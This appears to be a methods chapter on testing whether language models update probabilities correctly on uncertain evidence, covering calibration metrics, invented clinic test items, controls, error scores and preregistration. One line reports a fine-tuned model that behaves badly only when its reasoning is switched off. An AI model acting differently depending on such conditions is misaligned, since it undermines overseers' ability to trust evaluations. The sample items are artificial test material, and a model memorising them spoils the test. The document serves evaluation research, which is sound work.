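The role a prompt gives the model can also affect its confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence*, Xu, Wen and colleagues told models to answer as an expert, a layman, or someone of a particular race or gender, and found that their confidence shifted in stereotyped ways. The prompts with and without the note should therefore give the model the same role.

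### Reading token probabilities

The tester ends the prompt with something like "My answer is:" and reads the probability the model assigns to each permitted answer as the next token (a word or part of a word). The tester then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, which gives a credence for each answer much like the one Hofweber and colleagues define.

The raw probabilities are often too extreme. Temperature scaling, the usual correction, divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant fitted on a separate set of questions. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) needed a constant of 3.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B. With two options, this turns a raw probability of 99.9% into 89%. The correction is especially important in a test of updating because, without it, every shift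 in this model's log-odds would appear 3.3 times as large.

Token probabilities also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models and measured the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The models' stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.702, so a researcher could find either method better depending on which prompt they used to measure token probabilities.

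In a test of updating, the second version of the prompt should differ from the first only by including the note. A control version can add a note with no information, such as "The colleague hasn't seen the result", to show how much of the shift comes from the extra text.

Reasoning models cause a different problem. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated ones, but found that a model's reasoning often contained a phrase like "therefore the answer should be: C", which makes C a very likely final answer whatever doubts the model expressed earlier. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) avoids this by using only the probabilities of the words in the reasoning. These probabilities measure general confidence but not credence in a particular claim. Reading the probabilities before the reasoning starts doesn't work either because, as *What Single-Prompt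 Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes, they don't measure the answer the model eventually gives.

Many companies don't provide token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI and Claude among the services that don't return them, although Michael and colleagues obtained them for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Even with full access, the probability a model gives to "yes" may not be the credence the tester needs. If a patient has a 30% chance of being ill and the model is asked whether the patient is ill, "no" is the better answer, and a good model might give it a probability of 99%. That figure reflects how strongly the model favors "no" as an answer, but gives little indication of whether it estimates the chance of illness at 30% or 10%.

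### Counting answers

The tester can also ask the question many times in fresh conversations and use the share of "yes" answers as the probability. This needs no special access and works with reasoning models, but it has the same problem as token probabilities. A model that calculates 30% every time may answer "no" every time, which gives an estimate of zero. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that repetition measures how much a model agrees with itself, and that even the best models can be consistently wrong.

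Frequencies are also imprecise. Four runs of a yes-or-no question can give only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the true frequency is 30%, it takes about 2,100 runs to reduce the standard error to one percentage point.

Asking for a number on each run and averaging the results is usually better. Four such runs cost 6.8 times as much as one plain answer. If a model's stated probabilities for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between one answer with the note and one without it has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Averaging 25 runs of each reduces this to 1.4.

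*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds a fourth method, which converts hedges in the model's answer into distributions over probabilities. This could help researchers study what users learn from a model's ordinary prose, but a word like "probably" is too vague to distinguish 0.303 from 0.380.

For most tests of updating, the best choice is to average the probabilities the model states, because this measure refers to the right claim and works with any model. It also provided most of the predictive power for the best models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment. Token probabilities are a useful second measure for open models that answer without reasoning.

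### Why the before and after questions need separate conversations

If the tester asks for a probability, adds the note and asks again in the same conversation, the model can see its first answer. Kumaran and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then asked for a final answer, with the model's first answer either shown or replaced with "xx".

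Gemma 3 12B should have stayed as confident in its answer as before when the second prompt contained no new information. Its confidence stayed the same to within 0.001 on average when the answer was hidden, but was too high by 0.21 when the answer was visible. Across all conditions, including those where the prompt added advice, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible.

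In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even, and sometimes displayed the wrong choice as its own first answer. The model switched 74.5% of the time in those cases, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it was shown.

The standard procedure should therefore be to ask for the model's credence in the disease in two separate conversations, one without the note and one with it, as Jhang (2026) does in *Hearsay or Fact*. An item that also checks rigidity and separates reading errors from propagation errors needs eight conversations, four for P(H), P(E), P(H|E) and P(H|not E) before the note and four for the same quantities after it.

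If the model is asked for these figures together and has just written that P(H|E) is 0.529, P(H|not E) is 0.030 and the new P(E) is 0.70, it only has to combine them to get the new P(H). A correct answer shows that it can apply Jeffrey's rule to figures it has already given, but not that its answers in separate conversations are consistent with each other.

A shared conversation is also closer to how people use these models. A doctor might ask about a patient in the morning and paste in the note that afternoon. Suppose a model's probability rises from 0.20 to the correct 0.303 in separate conversations, but only to 0.22 when its first answer is visible. The model can evaluate the note, but its earlier answer makes it update too little.

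### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model gives each of five patients a 90% chance of having a disease, and four of them have it. It gives each of another five a 30% chance, and one of them has it.

For the Brier score, the outcome counts as 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and a lower score is better. The average squared gap here is

(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.7² + 4 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.17

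The expected calibration error (ECE) compares probabilities with outcomes in groups. The tester sorts the predictions into bins, usually ten of equal width, and finds the gap between the average probability and the share of claims that are true in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Here, 80% of the patients in the higher bin are ill instead of 90%, and 20% in the lower bin instead of 30%, so

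ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.3| = 0.10

A model that gave all ten patients a 50% chance would have an ECE of zero, because five of them are ill. Its Brier score would be worse, at 0.25, and its AUROC would be 0.5 instead of 0.80. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting AUROC alongside ECE for this reason.

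ECE also doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. The equivalent for our ten patients is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Most studies of language models measure confidence in the model's own answer, so the outcome is whether that answer was correct.

Scale AI uses another variant for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. This variant takes the root mean square of the calibration gaps, which gives more weight to large gaps.

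### How well calibrated models are

Early studies reached different conclusions about which measure of confidence to trust. Kim and Kang trace the idea of having models state their confidence to work in 2022 by Lin and colleagues and others. Also in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had models estimate the probability that a proposed answer was true. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers was a better guide than stated probabilities, most of which fell between 80 and 100%. Ni and colleagues found the same year that token probabilities worked better for less common questions. The studies used different models and questions, but Kim and Kang's results suggest that some of the disagreement came from how they measured token probabilities.

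More recent studies mostly find that models are overconfident, especially on hard questions. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on reading, science, logic and other questions. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

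The same study included a task with known probabilities, much like the items in a test of updating. The researchers told the models a person's sex and that the person had reached a certain age, then asked them to guess the age at death and give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They compared these probabilities with US life tables. The models gave an average probability of 34.2% for being within one year, when the correct figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for being within 20 years, when it was 92.0%. Their confidence rose by only 46 percentage points from the narrowest range to the widest, while the correct probability rose by 82.

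Reasoning models did much better on this task than chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037 rather than 0.150, and the correlation between their confidence and the true probability was 0.94 rather than 0.48. Their credences are therefore probably precise enough for a test of updating, at least when the prompt makes the difficulty of the question obvious.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found an equally clear effect of difficulty on calibration in 12 models. On standard tasks, confidence minus accuracy ranged from −0.025 for Claude to 0.408 for a small Qwen model. On hard tasks, every model was overconfident, by 0.196 to 0.629.

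People are also overconfident on hard questions, but *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that they were far less overconfident than models of similar accuracy. When people received input from a model, their accuracy improved but their overconfidence more than doubled. A doctor who relies on an overconfident model may therefore become overconfident too.

Calibration results in English may not hold in other languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated on knowledge questions in English. In African languages, the expected calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. Errors this large would make it hard to interpret any test of updating in those languages.

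### How training encourages overconfidence

One likely cause of overconfidence is that developers often train and evaluate models on whether their answers are right, with no credit for admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than one that admits when it doesn't know. Michael and colleagues add that training on human preferences may increase overconfidence if people prefer confident answers.

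Developers can reward calibration directly. In one scheme that Wang and colleagues study, a model states its confidence and loses points for the squared gap between this and the outcome:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the model makes the same 10% guess and states 90% confidence, its expected reward is 0.10 − 0.73 = −0.63. If it states 10%, the expected reward is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, which is the most it can get for that guess.

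But a model can learn only from the confidence values it produces. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small open reasoning models. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, and their confidence was usually high even when they were wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that training adjusts each value in proportion to how often the model already uses it, so a model that nearly always states 95% rarely learns that 30% would earn a higher reward.

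Training Qwen3-8B, one of the models, with this reward improved its ECE but not its AUROC. When the trained model was moved from an easier set of problems to a harder one, its success rate fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. The training had mostly corrected the model's average confidence, without making it better at telling which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence in the same model

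The experiment with city latitudes shows that a model can be too confident in one situation and too easily swayed in another. In some conditions, the second prompt included advice attributed to another language model, along with that model's accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues invented this other model, so they could choose its answer and state any accuracy from 50 to 100%. They used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident the real model should be after receiving the advice.

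When the advice agreed with its hidden first answer, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence by an average of 1.095 times the correct amount. When the advice disagreed, it changed its confidence by 2.58 times the correct amount. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, and the model would change its answer when it should have kept it.

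In a 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and their co-authors described two competing mechanisms. Seeing its own answer makes a model too confident, while contradiction makes it not confident enough. With opposing advice, the model's final confidence was too low by 0.30 if its answer was hidden, and too high by 0.086 if it was visible. The second error is smaller only because one mistake offset most of the other.

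Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, was also more likely to choose an answer when that answer was visible, but the researchers couldn't check its confidence because OpenAI didn't provide its token probabilities.

### Forecasting

Forecasting questions provide a stricter check because nobody knows the answers when the model makes its predictions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on one leaderboard in October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, scored better, at 0.081. By July 2026, the gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

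This is strong evidence that the best models can turn a lot of information into good probabilities. But the Brier score depends both on calibration and on how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, so equal scores don't imply equal calibration. The score also rates the forecast as a whole, so it doesn't show how much weight the forecaster gave each piece of evidence.

Some good forecasts also depend heavily on the software around the model. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, which covers tournaments between forecasting bots, reports that most winners average several forecasts, adjust the result for calibration, and cap very high and very low probabilities. If a bot never goes above 95%, for example, the cap will completely hide an update from 95% to 99%. The tester therefore needs to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole system.

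### A calibrated model that updates wrongly

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still update incorrectly on evidence. In the earlier clinic example, 20% of patients have the disease and 34% test positive. Half of the reports come from witnesses who are right 90% of the time, and half from witnesses who are right 60% of the time. Each prompt states which kind made the report.

Suppose a model ignores this information and treats every witness as average. It gives the disease a probability of 33.3% after any "positive" report and 10.3% after any "negative" one. The results for 2,000 patients, 1,000 for each kind of witness, would be as follows.

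| Report | Patients | Number ill | Correct credence | Model's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" from a 90% witness | 372 | 164 | 0.441 | 0.333 |
| "Positive" from a 60% witness | 468 | 116 | 0.248 | 0.333 |
| "Negative" from a 90% witness | 628 | 36 | 0.057 | 0.103 |
| "Negative" from a 60% witness | 532 | 84 | 0.158 | 0.103 |

The model gives 840 patients a 33.3% chance of being ill, and 280 of them (33.3%) are. It gives the other 1,160 a 10.3% chance, and 120 of them (10.3%) are ill. Its ECE is therefore zero, yet every one of its updates is wrong. Its credence should rise by 4.8 points after a "positive" from a 60% witness and by 24.1 points after one from a 90% witness, but it rises by 13.3 points in both cases.

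The problem barely changes the Brier score. The model scores 0.147, compared with 0.142 for correct updating and 0.160 for giving every patient a probability of 20%. A tester would need the diagnoses of about 560 patients to detect the difference between 0.147 and 0.142 at two standard errors.

Conversely, a model can respond to every report with exactly the right likelihood ratio and still be badly calibrated, for example if it starts from a credence of 0.40 in the disease when only 20% of patients have it.

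A tester could detect the model that ignores reliability by checking its calibration separately for each kind of witness. Among patients with a "positive" from a 60% witness, the model predicts that 33.3% are ill, but only 24.8% are. For this check, the tester needs many patients with known diagnoses and must already suspect that the model ignores reliability. With an answer key, the tester could find the same error without any diagnoses by using two prompts that differ only in the witness's reliability.

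## Writing the test items and scoring the answers

A test item consists of a short story, a report, and some questions about them. Before writing one, the tester has to decide how many of the probabilities to state in the story.

### Stated numbers or everyday judgments

If the story states every probability, as the clinic example does, the item has an exact reference answer. But it is then partly an arithmetic test, and current models are very good at arithmetic. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models how probable various claims were, such as that a textile plant would close. In separate conversations, the models also estimated the probability of a hidden state that bears on the claim, such as whether a newspaper was careful or careless, and the probability of the claim given each state. Potash used the law of total probability to combine these estimates into an implied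 probability for the claim, then measured the gap in log-odds between it and the model's direct answer. When simple stories stated every number, no model's average gap was above 0.055, which is about 1.4 percentage points near 50%.

The gaps were much larger when a story involved a chain of linked claims and described the evidence only in words, such as "most sources are careful". They averaged 0.16 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model. Six of the seven models stayed at or below 0.11 when a verbal story had a single hidden cause, so vague wording wasn't the main difficulty. Nearly every current model would therefore score well on a test made only of short calculations, and might also do so on one that just replaced the numbers with words.

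Everyday items give no probabilities, so the model has to estimate them all. For example, a bookkeeper says that a supplier paid its staff late, and the tester asks how likely it is that the supplier is in financial trouble. There is no answer key, so the tester can check only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. A model could therefore pass even if its estimates of what late wages indicate were badly wrong.

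Incoherence is a useful warning even so. Potash knew the correct answers to the verbal items too, because software had generated them from hidden numbers. Within every model, items with larger gaps also tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. (Part of this is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.)

A compromise is to state the source's error rates and ask the model for the other probabilities. Let H be the claim that the supplier is in trouble and E the claim that it paid its staff late. Suppose the model gives P(E) = 0.40, P(H|E) = 0.60 and P(H|not E) = 0.25, and a bookkeeper who is right 70% of the time then says that the supplier paid late. The model's credence in E should rise to 0.61, and its credence in H should become 0.60 × 0.61 + 0.25 × 0.39 = 0.46. This answer is calculated from the model's initial probabilities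 and the bookkeeper's error rate, so the tester doesn't need to know how often late wages really mean trouble.

It makes sense to use all three kinds of item and report their scores separately.

### A template

This version of the clinic example has an invented disease and a clerk in place of the witness:

> At a clinic in Quorrin, 20% of patients with a certain rash have marl fever. Every patient with the rash has one blood test. The test is positive for 90% of those with marl fever and 20% of those without it. A clerk, who sees the result but knows nothing else about the patient, always reports it as "positive" or "negative". An audit found that the clerk says "positive" after 70% of positive results and 30% of negative ones, whether or not the patient has marl fever. The clerk says that one of these patients tested positive.

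The "before" version leaves out the last sentence, so the two prompts differ only in the report. Each version ends with one of four questions:

1. What is the probability that this patient has marl fever?
2. What is the probability that this patient's test was positive?
3. Suppose a completely reliable check shows that the test was positive. What is the probability that this patient has marl fever?
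4. Suppose a completely reliable check shows that the test was negative. What is the probability that this patient has marl fever?

Eight separate conversations give P(H), P(E), P(H|E) and P(H|not E), each once without the report and once with it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) elicits probabilities both in separate chats and in a single chat, which it describes as the weaker test.

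If the tester does use a single chat, they should vary the order of the questions. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told two older models that one of two hospital workers had performed surgery, then asked which was the doctor. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, it gave a probability of 100% in all 210 sessions. When it made those estimates last, its median answer was 95%.

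Invented content prevents a model from answering from memory. Filbry and colleagues generated a new world for each problem, with fictional protein classes and experiments. Potash also used invented names, and flagged 238 items in which the names looked too much alike. Similar names, such as the Vigoum Gazette and the Vigoun Gazette, can cause mistakes that are unrelated to probability.

The numbers should vary as well. Software can draw them at random, calculate the reference answer, and discard unsuitable items. Potash kept only items in which the main probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.9 and the hidden state E changed the probability of the claim H by at least 0.10 to 0.15. Without the second condition, P(H|E) and P(H|not E) could be almost equal, and a model could give the right probability for H whatever probability it assigned to E.

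### Controls

Each control changes one thing in the template.

| Change | Correct credence in the disease | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The printout shows a positive result, and there is no clerk | 0.529 | The model misunderstands the blood test |
| The clerk is right 50% of the time | 0.200 | It gives weight to a worthless report |
| The clerk is right 30% of the time | 0.121 | It ignores the direction of the evidence |
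| The clerk says that the printer is out of paper | 0.200 | Any extra sentence moves its answer |
| The same story in different words | 0.303 | Its answer depends on the phrasing |
| The test turns blue or amber, and the two colours swap meanings | 0.303 | It responds to the label and not the error rates |
| A new story with the same numbers | 0.303 | It relies on associations with the subject |

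The items use colours instead of "positive" because "positive" already sounds like evidence of disease, so a model could update in the right direction without reading the error rates.

The irrelevant report can be modeled on the coin experiments by Li and colleagues, who sometimes replaced the new observations with a passage about a town library, which should not have changed the model's estimate. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used an even simpler check, comparing two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. A test of updating can do the same by running the "before" version twice and treating the second set of answers as if it came after a report. Any average shift between the two sets is noise.

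The tester can also change how the story describes the source while keeping its error rates fixed. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* describes a similar experiment, in which the reporter was "a Black male professor" in one prompt and "another participant" in another. That experiment didn't tell the model how reliable the reporter was, so the description could legitimately affect the answer. In the template, the audit establishes the clerk's reliability, so any shift caused by the description is a bias.

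### The scores

Zhu and Griffiths tested models against identities from probability theory in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024). The scores below use the same idea but split each error according to where it arose. "Old" answers come from the version without the report, and "new" answers come from the version with it.

- **Total-probability error** is old P(H) minus the figure that the other old answers imply, which is old P(H|E) × old P(E) + old P(H|not E) × old P(not E). It shows whether the model was coherent to begin with.
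- **Rigidity error** is the change in P(H|E), and separately in P(H|not E), minus any change that the story justifies. In the template, neither should change. If the clerk had also seen the patient, as in the earlier example, P(H|E) should rise from 0.529 to 0.681.
- **Reading error** is new P(E) minus the correct credence in E. Multiplying it by old P(H|E) − old P(H|not E) gives its effect on H.
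- **Propagation error** is new P(H) minus the figure that Jeffrey's rule gives from the model's new P(E) and its old conditional probabilities.

If the model's old conditional probabilities are correct, its total error about H is the propagation error plus the effect of the reading error. If they are wrong, the total also includes the error the model would still have made about H with the correct credence in E and no propagation error.

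A fifth score, the slope, compares answers across several reliabilities. It needs more than one report, so it comes after the example.

### A worked audit

Suppose a model gives these answers to the template. Without the report, every answer is correct and the total-probability error is zero.

| Probability of | Without the report | With the report | Correct with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive test | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.546 |
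| The disease | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.303 |
| The disease, if the test was positive | 0.529 | 0.60 | 0.529 |
| The disease, if the test was negative | 0.030 | 0.10 | 0.030 |

The model's credence in the disease is too high by 0.217. Its own credence of 0.80 in a positive test, combined with its old conditional probabilities, implies

0.529 × 0.80 + 0.030 × 0.20 = 0.43

The model's answer was 0.52, so 0.09 of the error, from 0.43 to 0.52, is propagation error. The remaining 0.127, from 0.303 to 0.43, is reading error, because the model gave the clerk's word too much weight.

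The new conditional probabilities in the last two rows of the table imply a probability of illness of 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.50, so about 0.07 of the 0.09 propagation error comes from failures of rigidity. After the clerk reports "positive", the model gives illness a higher probability whatever the test showed, as though the report were evidence of illness beyond the test result. The remaining 0.02 comes from inconsistency among the new answers.

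Reading and propagation errors can also cancel. If the model had put the test at 0.80 but the disease at 0.303, its final answer would be exactly correct despite a reading error of 0.127 and a propagation error of −0.127.

On an everyday item, the mistake behind a "propagation error" could just as easily be in the conditional probabilities or P(E) as in P(H), although the name implies that P(H) is wrong. When a model's direct answer for P(H) differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds from the value implied by its other answers, Potash compared both with the truth. The implied value was closer 64% of the time for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Haiku, so replacing Haiku's direct answers with the implied ones would usually have made them worse.

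### Recognizing a strategy from its answers

A single answer rarely shows which strategy a model is using, but answers at several levels of reliability often do. Before testing any model, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the answers that several rival rules would produce. The table below uses the same method to show the credence in the disease after the clerk says "positive", for four levels of reliability. The "certain" column is for the printout.

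| Strategy | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Certain | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct updating | 0.121 | 0.200 | 0.303 | 0.441 | 0.529 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Treating the report as certain | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Ignoring reliability (treating every clerk as 70% reliable) | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.529 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Using the reliability as the new P(E) | 0.180 | 0.280 | 0.380 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
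| Uniform under-reaction (half the correct shift) | 0.156 | 0.200 | 0.248 | 0.307 | 0.347 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Anchoring halfway on its earlier 20% | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.251 | 0.320 | 0.365 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Anchoring halfway on an irrelevant 60% | 0.360 | 0.400 | 0.451 | 0.520 | 0.565 | 0.38 | 1.01 |

To get the slope, the tester measures how far the model's log-odds on H moved at each of the four reliabilities and fits a straight line to these shifts against the correct ones, which here are −0.60, 0, 0.55 and 1.15. The intercept is the line's value when the clerk is right half the time and the report should have no effect.

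Testing a single reliability isn't enough, because the model that ignores reliability is exactly right about the 70% clerk. The model that uses the reliability as its new P(E) moves its credence from 0.200 to 0.280 after a worthless report, even though its slope of 0.82 looks good.

Uniform under-reaction seems to be common. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports slopes below 1 for every model tested. But a model anchored on its own earlier answer gives almost the same figures, within two points throughout the table. Asking each question in a separate conversation rules out anchoring on an earlier answer, but the model could still anchor on the 20% base rate in the story. The tester can check for anchoring by adding an irrelevant number, such as that 60% of the clinic's patients arrive by bus. An under-reacting model will still answer 0.200 for the 50% clerk,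 while the anchored model in the last row moves to 0.400.

A model's credence in E can distinguish strategies that give the same credence in H. Suppose a model gives H a credence of 0.529 after a report from the 70% clerk. If its credence in E was 1.00, it misread the report. If its credence in E was 0.546 but it then reasoned as if the result were certainly positive, it read the report correctly and the whole error of 0.227 is propagation error. Fitting a second line for E makes the same distinction across all the reliabilities.

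The items should also start from credences on both sides of 50%, so that the tester can tell a drift towards even odds from a response to the report. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), a study of people, estimated how much of their earlier log-odds people kept and how strongly they responded to each informative signal. Their reported beliefs shrank towards even odds, and they over-reacted to the signals. If a model keeps only 80% of its log-odds whenever the prompt gets longer, a starting credence of 0.20 will drift up to 0.25 without any evidence. This looks like over-reaction to "positive" reports and under-reaction to "negative" ones.

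### Noise and sample size

If the tester asks each question once, the 5-point spread in repeated answers assumed in the previous section gives the propagation error in the audit a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the model's 9-point error could easily be noise. Noise would be a much less likely explanation if the tester averaged 25 runs of each question.

Averaging the sizes of the errors doesn't solve the problem. A perfectly coherent model with this much noise would have an average absolute propagation error of 5.5 points, since positive and negative errors no longer cancel. Potash avoided this by asking some items in three wordings. For each item, let r be the average gap over the wordings and s² the variance between them. Then

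persistent error² = average of r² − (average of s²)/3

The subtraction removes the noise that is still left in an average of three answers. If an item's propagation errors are 0.05, 0.09 and 0.13, the wording makes little difference and nearly all of the error is persistent. If they are 0.21, −0.12 and 0.18, the mean is again 0.09, but noise alone could explain it. (A single item gives only a rough idea, so the formula averages over many.)

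In Potash's experiment, Gemini and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, both had an average gap of 0.26. The persistent error was 0.28 for Gemini but 0.11 for GLM, whose interval included zero. Averaging several answers should therefore help GLM much more than Gemini.

Repeating an item can't show how the model would do on other items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise due to the choice of questions, and more runs per item reduce only the first. Suppose the true propagation error varies between items with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each run adds 7 points of noise. With 1,000 runs, testing 40 items 25 times each gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while testing 200 items five times each gives 0.7.

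Three runs per item are enough to separate noise from persistent error. The usual formula for the number of items needed to detect an average error of 2 points, with an 80% chance of success, then gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10² + 0.07²/3) / 0.02² ≈ 228

Each item requires 21 questions: all four questions without the report, the same four with the report at each of four reliabilities, and one about the printout. The full test has about 14,400 questions. At the average prices Potash paid per answer, it would cost about $36 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $640 with xAI's Grok 4.7.

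This assumes that the items are independent, and paraphrases of one story aren't. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question but analyzed the results by question, so 180 prompts counted as 30 questions. The same problem arises when many items share a template. If 200 items come from 20 stories, and errors within a story have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as 54 independent items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for such clusters, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates them.

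Wording also adds uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends sampling more items and more prompt templates, and treating an interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on the real uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual error bars, based on the central limit theorem, are generally much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

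Models should answer the same items, so that differences in difficulty cancel when the models are compared. Potash took the difference between two models' gaps on each item and randomly flipped the signs of these differences 20,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce an average as large as the one observed. Seven models make 21 pairs, so the analysis also has to correct for the number of comparisons.

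Researchers who find no error should report how large an error their test could have missed. In one comparison, Shao and colleagues found a difference of 0.0004, with an interval from −0.0023 to 0.0031. They had preregistered a precision target of ±0.0046, so they could treat the result as evidence that any difference was tiny, rather than as a failure to find one.

### Probabilities of 0 and 1

The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so a single answer of 0 or 1 can make a slope unusable. Vitali and Banaji had planned to use standard tests on their hospital data, but in at least 99% of trials the models gave a probability of exactly 0% that a nurse performs surgery. This made the likelihood ratios infinite and the planned tests unsuitable, so the researchers had to use other tests.

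Potash raised every answer below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowered every answer above 0.99 to 0.99. Between 6.6% and 9.6% of each model's answers were at or beyond these limits. Setting the limit at 0.001 instead raised Gemini's average gap from 0.26 to 0.37 and put it behind GLM. A tester should therefore repeat the analysis with other limits, and on the plain probability scale, where an answer of 0 can be used unchanged.

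If the tester estimates a probability by counting answers, a common correction adds half a count to each side. For k "yes" answers out of n, the log-odds are then log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)). Guo and colleagues used this with 200 to 500 runs per question. The correction keeps the log-odds finite but also limits them. With 500 runs, the highest possible value is 6.9. A model that already says "yes" 490 times starts at 3.8, so the tester can't observe an upward shift of more than 3.1. If the evidence moved the model further than that, the model would seem to under-react because of this limit.

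Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether the shift depended on the starting probability, but both are calculated using the same baseline answers. If the baseline is too high by chance, the starting probability looks high and the shift looks small, which creates a false relationship between them. To avoid this, they used half of the baseline runs for the starting probability and the other half for the shift, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

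### Fixing the plan in advance

A tester who can rerun everything for a few dollars can also keep changing the prompt until an interesting result appears. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated such choices across 2,430 reasonable ways of running an anchoring experiment on language models. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, each with a plausible design.

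Vaccaro's remedy is to register the plan publicly before collecting data. For a test of updating, the plan should include:

- the exact version of each model and its settings, including how much it reasons. Kaplan found that a model fine-tuned on harmful advice could behave normally with reasoning switched on and badly with it switched off.
- every prompt, word for word, along with the number of earlier drafts and the models used to try them out.
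- the rule for extracting a probability from each response, and for handling refusals. When Potash improved this rule, 125 of Haiku's 1,890 recorded answers changed.
- the main score, the limits for extreme probabilities, and the smallest error worth detecting.
- the table of strategies, with predicted answers for every item.

Some economists think preregistration is pointless for such cheap experiments, because a researcher can explore first and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is what makes undisclosed searching so tempting, and that a registered history of pilots at least makes dishonesty riskier. This seems right, but tests of updating allow a stronger safeguard. Software can generate new stories and numbers without limit, so the tester can develop the prompts on one set of items and draw the final set only after registering the plan.

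Li and colleagues did something similar with models instead of items, deriving seven predictions from their smaller models and fixing them before running the larger ones. The plan can also allow changes if it states the rule for making them. For example, the rule might be that if more than 10% of pilot answers are 0 or 1, the tester will replace the items with ones whose reference answers are nearer to 50%.

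## First test: updating on evidence taken as certain

In the simplest clinic item, there is no clerk, and the doctor has a printout showing a positive result. Credence in the disease should rise from 0.20 to 0.529. A tester needs to know that a model can make this update before interpreting its answers to items with the clerk.

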